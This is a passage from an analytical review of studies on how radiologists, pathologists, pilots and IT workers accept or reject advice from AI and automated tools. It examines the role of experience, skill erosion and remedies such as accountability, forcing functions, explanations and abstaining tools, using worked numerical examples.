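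When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower than when the advice was correct. All three experience groups did about equally well with correct advice, which might suggest that the very experienced radiologists rejected only the wrong suggestions.

The published results don't show whether the experienced radiologists were better at telling right advice from wrong or just less willing to change their minds, because no one rated the mammograms without advice. Suppose that, without advice, the very experienced group would have been right 75% of the time and the inexperienced group 50% (both figures are invented). Right advice would then have corrected 29% of the experienced group's errors and 59% of the inexperienced group's. Wrong advice would have spoiled 39%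 of the experienced group's right answers and 60% of the inexperienced group's. On these figures, the experienced radiologists would just have been less willing to change their minds, but on other figures they would have been better at telling right advice from wrong.

A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, or bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms and once without it. The software made at least one false mark on half of the scans. Three radiologists were trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were certified radiologists, and three were certified neuroradiologists.

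At the places that the software had wrongly marked, the trainees were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. The certified radiologists were certain in 18 readings without it and 14 with it, a change that could be due to chance, and the neuroradiologists were certain in 19 both times. The false marks also led the trainees to recommend a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, compared with 9 times without the software.

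This is good evidence that those three neuroradiologists could dismiss a false mark, but it hardly tests whether they would also dismiss a true one. The scans contained 12 real aneurysms, so each group of three readers had 36 chances to find one. The neuroradiologists found 94% of them alone and 97% with the software, missing about two without help and one with it. They therefore had almost no opportunity to reject a true mark that they needed. The trainees found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software, so they seem to have accepted its marks readily whether they were true or false.

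Kim and colleagues had also shown all the readers five correct examples beforehand to build their trust, and told them to look at the software's marks before looking at the scan. The neuroradiologists still resisted the false marks, but there were only three of them, which is too few to say much about neuroradiologists in general.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison needed. It compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones (radiographers are the professionals who take X-ray images). Each participant looked at bone X-rays from three patients and said whether they showed an injury or disease. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI model, followed by the model's verdict and its percentage confidence, and could change their answers.

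| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right: correct before and after advice** | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |
| **AI wrong: correct before and after advice** | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| **Share of wrong answers corrected by right advice** | 23% | 30% |
| **Share of right answers spoiled by wrong advice** | 16% | 6% |

*The last two rows divide the net change in accuracy by the share of answers that could have changed in that direction.*

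The qualified radiographers gained slightly more from right advice than the students did and lost less from wrong advice, as we would expect if experience protected people. They also said less often that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (19% compared with 33%), so they seem to have been more selective about when to change them.

However, the qualified radiographers gave only 39 final answers in cases where the AI was wrong, so their loss of 4.3 percentage points amounts to fewer than two answers. Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The participants' first answers also concerned single images, while their final answers concerned all of a patient's images together, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the other images.

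The AI was also unusually poor. Rainey and colleagues deliberately used a model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 clinical examinations, and they collected their data in 2021. The qualified radiographers might respond differently to a more accurate tool, because they would have less reason to doubt it.

Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 pathology experts, using finer bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. They measured reliance on the AI with a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. Reliance averaged 0.51 and fell by 0.06 with each of the three steps up in experience, so the most experienced participants scored about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. Reliance also fell slightly as people's confidence in their unaided estimates rose. The analysis included both experience and confidence, so the effect of experience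 isn't simply an effect of confidence.

This result can't show whether the experienced pathologists were better at telling right advice from wrong, because it combines the two. The AI's advice moved 67 of the 560 estimates across a clinically important threshold, correcting 29 and making 38 wrong. Those 38 are the negative consultations that make up the 7% rate. The finding about experience doesn't use these separate counts. Also, only two of the participants had less than five years' experience.

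The measure also counts any difference between a pathologist's two estimates as reliance on the AI, even if she moved away from its advice. Suppose she first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60%, and two weeks later she estimates 30%. Her reliance score is 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, the same as if she had moved from 40% to 45%. More experienced pathologists may give more consistent estimates when they see the same image twice, which would make them look less reliant on the AI even if it influenced them just as much.

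### Studies in which experience gave little protection

Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists, far more than the other imaging studies did, and measured how AI assistance affected their readings of chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more than accurate ones either.

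Yu and colleagues examined the overall change in radiologists' performance, which combines gains from right advice with losses from wrong advice. An experienced radiologist who rejected more of both could end up with the same overall change as an inexperienced one who accepted more of both. A hospital that wants to know who will benefit from a tool can still use the result, but it doesn't show whether experience affects how people treat advice, or whether experienced radiologists are better at spotting the tool's mistakes.

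In aviation, experience has even been linked to more errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation created opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

Experienced pilots may also have spent years working with automation that rarely fails. If people check a reliable tool less over time, as the attention account predicts, the most experienced pilots have had the most time to lose the habit of checking. This explanation is an inference, but it shows why studies should measure experience in the field and familiarity with a tool separately. A radiologist, for example, may have read scans for 20 years but used AI for only six months. The result also covers only problems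 that the automation didn't signal, so it can't show whether experienced pilots were better or worse at accepting correct instructions.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed a wider range of studies and also found that both novices and experts over-rely on automation.

Measured skill may not protect people either. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. They ranked the readers by their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, and the cancers by how many readers missed them. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, most of which it had marked, but the six strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones.

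The best readers could lose the most detections without being more easily misled, because they would have found more cancers on their own. Suppose the software misses 100 difficult cancers, of which a strong reader working alone would find 60 and a weak reader 20. If the absence of a mark makes each of them dismiss a quarter of the cancers they would have found, the strong reader loses 15 and the weak reader only 5.

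The result also depends on six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers into strong and weak after analysing the data. Some of the six may have had a lucky session and would have done worse the next time with or without the software. The software also predates today's AI systems, but Taib and colleagues found a large loss of the same kind with newer AI.

Povyakalo and colleagues grouped the cancers by difficulty rather than by whether the software had marked them, so their analysis tests only indirectly whether strong readers can tell right advice from wrong. The Greek teachers' results are no clearer. The AI label had a detectable effect among younger teachers, who had presumably taught for fewer years, but also among those with postgraduate degrees.

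### Why reliance might change with experience

Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 for accountants and auditors who use decision aids. It predicts that people with little experience of a task will rely most on an aid, because they can't assess its advice, so the aid in effect makes the decision. As people gain experience, they can compare the advice with their own view and depend on it less. The theory implies that an aid is most dangerous when its user has much less expertise than the aid was designed for.

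The aneurysm and pathology studies fit this prediction. Rosbach and colleagues also cite Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), who found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their diagnoses when a decision-support system disagreed with them. But the theory is mainly about novices who rely too much, and it doesn't explain why experts would reject helpful advice.

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury argue that experience makes people better at judging a tool's advice and using it, but also more averse to advice. This skill grows quickly at first and then more slowly, because people learn most in their early years. A person's performance with the tool, compared with working alone, should therefore rise with experience and later fall.

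Suppose, as an invented example, that after *x* years of experience, ability adds 10√*x* percentage points to what a worker gains from the tool, and aversion takes away 2*x* points. The net gain is 8 points after one year and peaks at 12.5 points after about six years, when another year takes away as much through aversion as it adds through ability. It falls back to 8 points after 16 years and to zero after 25. If aversion also levelled off, the gain might never fall, so the prediction depends on how fast ability and aversion each grow.

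Allen and Choudhury tested the idea with 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. These workers deal with "tickets", requests for help with problems such as a lost password or a faulty server. The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and workers could spend half an hour finding the right one. A new tool compared the text of a ticket with the instructions and listed the closest matches. The worker chose one and checked details such as the server's address, and the tool then carried out the instructions.

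Workers had four hours to resolve eight tickets. Most workers received four problems twice, with small changes, and solved each one once by hand and once with the tool. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this. The organisers checked that the right instructions always appeared somewhere on the list.

Only workers with moderate experience resolved significantly more tickets with the tool than by hand. Those with ten or more years did about equally well either way. Those with three years or less did worse with the tool, which the theory had not predicted.

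Workers who didn't want to use any of the tool's suggestions could "release" a ticket, leaving it for someone to resolve by hand later. According to the tool's records, both the least and the most experienced workers often released tickets when the tool had given them the right answer. The least experienced workers released harder tickets, which took colleagues at their level about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted, but the tickets that the most experienced workers released were no harder than the ones they attempted. On the tickets workers attempted, success with the tool rose steadily with experience, though the trend fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals.

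In interviews, inexperienced workers said they released tickets because they didn't know what to do with them. Experienced workers said the tool gave them too little information, and that a fix might damage other systems connected to the one at fault. They expected to answer for the consequences. One with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

A sense of responsibility can make people follow advice as well as reject it. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because ignoring it would be a legal risk. A radiologist expects blame for ignoring a mark that turns out to be an aneurysm, just as an IT worker expects blame for running a script that brings down a server, so both avoid the error that would be harder to defend. In the 1998 flight simulations,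 pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Unlike most of the imaging studies, the IT experiment can provide direct evidence that experienced people reject correct advice, but it provides little evidence about how they handle wrong advice. Each of the 154 workers used the tool on about four tickets, and its top suggestion was wrong on about a tenth of them. That makes roughly 60 wrong suggestions in total, too few to show whether experienced workers were better at spotting them.

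The experiment may also exaggerate the harm caused by caution. A released ticket counted as a failure, but in ordinary work someone would then resolve it by hand, so the company would still get a solution, only later. A senior worker who releases a ticket because she can't tell what a script will do to a live server may be making a reasonable trade.

The company that ran the experiment could not assign experience at random, and the organisers wrote a separate pool of tickets for each rank of staff. The rise and fall also appeared among middle-ranking staff alone, who all drew from the same pool, so differences between tickets probably don't explain it. The evidence that aversion caused the fall is weaker, because nobody measured aversion directly and Allen and Choudhury describe their analysis of the causes as exploratory.

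It is uncertain whether the same rise and fall occurs among professional reviewers. IT support workers fix faults instead of judging cases, and they spent only about a quarter of their day on tickets. They can also often see at once whether a fix has worked, whereas a judge may never learn whether she was right to overrule a risk score. The national security professionals gave little weight to advice on forecasts, which provides some support for the idea that experts are averse to advice, though they discounted advice from people equally. The aneurysm study measured radiologists' performance with and without the tool and showed no clear drop in benefit from the moderately to the very experienced, but six people are probably too few to reveal one.

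### Whether skill lasts when people work with a tool

Even if experience protects reviewers, using the tool may weaken that protection. The theory of technology dominance predicts that people who keep using a decision aid will gradually lose the skills it replaces. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination whose quality doctors measure by the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

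In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The centres then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after, a relative drop of about a fifth. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

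The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. The patients examined after the centres introduced AI may have had fewer adenomas to find. Critics also pointed out that the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those done with AI, so tiredness or haste could have lowered the detection rate.

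Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may have kept their ability to recognise an adenoma but grown used to waiting for the software to point one out, and so searched less actively when it was off. Either would harm patients, but a bad habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether their detection rate recovered.

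How much a loss like this matters depends on how often doctors have to work without the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which using AI raised doctors' adenoma detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. If AI added 9 percentage points to the rate in examinations with it and took 6 from the rate in those without it, a clinic would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than 40% of examinations. The true gain could be smaller, though. If the same doctors work both with and without AI in a trial, any decline in their unaided performance will make the AI look more helpful than it is.

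The experienced radiologists and pathologists in the studies above mostly learned their work before AI tools were common. Doctors who train with these tools from the start may have less practice judging cases alone after the same number of years, so their experience may protect them less. The Polish study can't test this, because its doctors were already skilled when they began using AI.

Evidence from other centres would help show whether the Polish result reflects AI or local circumstances. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review whose literature search was last updated in August 2026, still relies on this one before-and-after study for its finding on lost skill. The review treats the result as a signal that needs further testing and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

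## Attempts to correct reliance

An intervention that changes how reviewers use a tool is also evidence about why they misuse it. If reviewers accept wrong advice because they have stopped checking, it should help to hold them accountable or make them think first. If they reject right advice because they distrust the tool, they should use it more when they have some control over it or know its record. If they combine the tool's evidence badly with their own, for example by counting the same evidence twice, they need training in how to weigh it, or an employer who gives each case to either the person or the tool. (Agarwal and colleagues estimated that dividing cases in this way would usually work better than having radiologists use the AI.)

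A remedy can also appear to work when it has only made people more suspicious, so that under-reliance rises as over-reliance falls.

### Accountability

As the attention account predicts, holding people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced automation errors in the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. But in the 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. The experimenters did not assign these feelings at random, however, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and make fewer errors. If so, making a careless pilot feel accountable might not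 help.

Pilots may also have gained little from added accountability because they already answer for their decisions at work. If so, accountability would help volunteers with nothing at stake more than it would help judges or radiologists.

Reliance also depends on what people are accountable for. Auditors in Gomaa's study relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. An employer who questions inspectors only when they depart from the tool's advice could also make them rely on it more.

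### Warnings and training

Skitka tested several other remedies on 144 students in the simulated cockpit. The monitoring aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. The experimenters told some crews that they could check the aid against their gauges and others that they must. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

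Only the lesson about errors reduced how often crews followed wrong instructions. Crews who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews who were told only that they could check. Crews who were told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member made no detectable difference.

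None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The lesson may have made students more suspicious of the aid's instructions without making them watch the gauges more closely. A suspicious student can reject a wrong instruction, but she has to keep watching the gauges to catch an event the aid has missed. Skitka does not report how each group handled the aid's correct instructions, so the trained crews may have rejected more of those too.

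Another approach is to display the contrary evidence prominently. Skitka asked participants to imagine an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. Participants did not generally prefer the computer, and were more likely to follow a source when it was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look for other evidence, not because they discount it once they have it.

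Reading two percentages on a page is much easier than reading gauges while flying, so these scenarios can't show how people would behave under pressure. But they suggest that an auditor might benefit more from seeing the relevant invoice beside the tool's verdict than from being told to check it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Some designers try to make people think before they accept a tool's answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

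Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying a simulated AI's suggestions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, and sometimes with its level of confidence. In the delayed versions, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

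| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picked the right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | n/a | 64% | 48% |

*These figures concern the ingredient to remove, not its replacement.*

The forcing versions reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, they restored slightly less than half of the accuracy that people had lost compared with working without AI.

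Total accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67% of the time with the forcing versions. The gain of 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong slightly outweighed the loss of about 5 points on the rest.

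Even so, people seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong. If we count picking the right ingredient as accepting right advice, d-prime rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, though this is a rough calculation from rounded and adjusted averages. The evidence is weaker for the complete answer, which included the replacement. There, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time when it appeared at once and 26% with the forcing versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

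The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so pausing may help people as much as recording their own judgement first. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex than the ordinary ones, but they did not like them significantly less or find the task harder. However, people who liked the system they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses the version its doctors prefer could therefore choose one with which they miss more of the AI's errors.

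Clean tests with professionals are harder to find. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians proposed a plan for a patient with chest pain before consulting an AI system. But every physician did this, so there was no comparison group for judging whether planning first helped.

### Explanations

A reviewer who can see why a tool reached its answer might spot bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease,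 a long-term lung condition.

Researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of a medical image that had influenced the model. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had made systematically biased.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they saw biased predictions, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this drop. Yet the explanations gave clinicians a good reason to reject the advice. The University of Michigan reported that the explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

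Clinicians may not have studied the explanations, or may have studied them without seeing the problem. A highlighted patch shows the part of the image that influenced the model, but the clinician still has to work out what the model detected there and whether it matters. More accountability might lead clinicians to study the explanations but would do little to help them see the problem.

The meal experiment also gives little reason to expect explanations to correct reliance, because people who saw wrong advice with an explanation did far worse than people without AI.

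Explanations don't seem to add much when the advice is good, either. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the conditions in that order, so even the gain from the predictions may partly come from seeing the scans a second time.

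Studies that use only correct advice can make explanations look better than they are, because a clinician who accepted all the advice without reading it would get a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledged that incorrect advice could have different effects.

### Letting people adjust the tool's forecast

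Distrust calls for a different remedy, such as letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, with money at stake. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and they did better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seem to have wanted only some control.

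A tight limit on adjustments also limits the harm they can do. If people can move each forecast by at most 2 percentile points, they can add at most 2 points to the average error. In the 2015 admissions experiment, people's own predictions were about 4 points worse than the model's, so even the worst adjustments within that limit would have done less harm than rejecting the model.

This remedy makes people more willing to accept a tool without requiring them to get better at spotting its errors. It helps when the algorithm is more accurate than its users, but could lead them to rely too much on a less accurate one.

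It is also unclear how to apply the result to professionals, because most of them already have more control than these volunteers did. Bail judges can overrule a risk score completely, and they still do so too often. To copy the experiment, a court would have to limit their overrides. Allegheny County does something similar by requiring a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation. But judges may not welcome limited control as volunteers might, because they would be losing most of what they had rather than gaining a little.

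Publishing a tool's record is a less intrusive way to reduce distrust, but the evidence that it works is mixed. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the source of the advice had been thoroughly tested. In the 2015 experiments, however, people became less willing to use a model after seeing how it had performed.

### Tools that sometimes decline to advise

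People might also pay more attention to a tool that gives advice less often. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this on 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had four or five options, two of them equally good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

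One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group read that their AI would give advice only when it rated that advice as useful. The researchers randomly picked two of the middle four decisions, and on those this group's AI displayed "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
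| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

*Share of recommendations on the last two decisions that people switched to.*

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skill most highly, and the researchers didn't check whether they had professional qualifications. Their actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to the AI's silence, so the result concerns perceived rather than actual expertise. The small drop among everyone else could be due to chance.

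Having the AI sometimes decline to advise seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in its advice. When their first answer was wrong, those whose AI always advised accepted its correction 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Those whose AI sometimes declined accepted it 60.6% of the time early on and 67.2% later. Nobody learned whether the advice was right, so seeing the AI make mistakes can't explain the drop in the first group.

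Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people tire of comparing each recommendation with their own view. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimated that this reduction accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. They also measured effort after the decisions, so people who had accepted more advice may have remembered the work as easier.

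Another possible cause is the advice that the comparison group received. When people had already made a good choice, one AI gave no advice, while the other recommended an equally good alternative, so switching gained them nothing. The researchers found no sign that repeated disagreement had caused the decline, but the experiment still compares giving no advice with giving advice that was often useless.

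The AI's advice was always right, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at judging it. Self-rated experts became more accurate relative to everyone else when the AI sometimes declined to give advice, but accepting its advice more often would have improved anyone's accuracy.

A working tool would probably give no advice when its confidence was low, which would make its remaining advice more accurate. The reviewer could also infer from the missing advice that a case was hard. But she might instead take it to mean that nothing was wrong, as some mammogram readers seem to have done when software left a cancer unmarked. A message such as "not assessed" might prevent this, but nobody in the finance experiment faced a case where missing advice could hide a problem.

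### When it is worth trading one error for the other

A remedy that only makes reviewers warier can still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. Suppose accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm, and a new rule lowers reviewers' acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and of right advice from 90% to 78%. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d-prime, stays at about 1.03.

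| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Rule | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | Before | 60 | 90 | 690 |
| **100** | After | 40 | 198 | 598 |
| **20** | Before | 12 | 98 | 218 |
| **20** | After | 8 | 216 | 296 |

*Each rejection of right advice counts as 1 unit of harm and each acceptance of wrong advice as 10.*

With the less accurate tool, the rule is worth having even though total errors rise from 150 to 238. With the more accurate tool, the same rule does more harm than good, because it stops professionals from accepting wrong advice in only four cases and leads them to reject right advice in 118 additional cases. The rule's benefit and harm are equal when the tool is wrong in about 5.7% of cases. A hospital that introduces such a rule for a poor tool should reconsider it when the tool improves.

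With the same costs, a reviewer deciding a single case should reject the advice if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A researcher who counted only the reviewer's errors would often call this under-reliance.

Skitka's reactor scenario raises a similar problem. Participants tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, especially when leaving it running might endanger people's health. Skitka described this as a bias towards action, but shutting down can be the right choice even when the less reliable source recommends it. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show none. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources err independently, there is a 31% chance that the reactor is overheating. If failing to shut down an overheating reactor is ten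 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, the operator should shut it down. If the chance of overheating was only 1% beforehand, the chance given both readings is about 0.4%, and she should leave it running.
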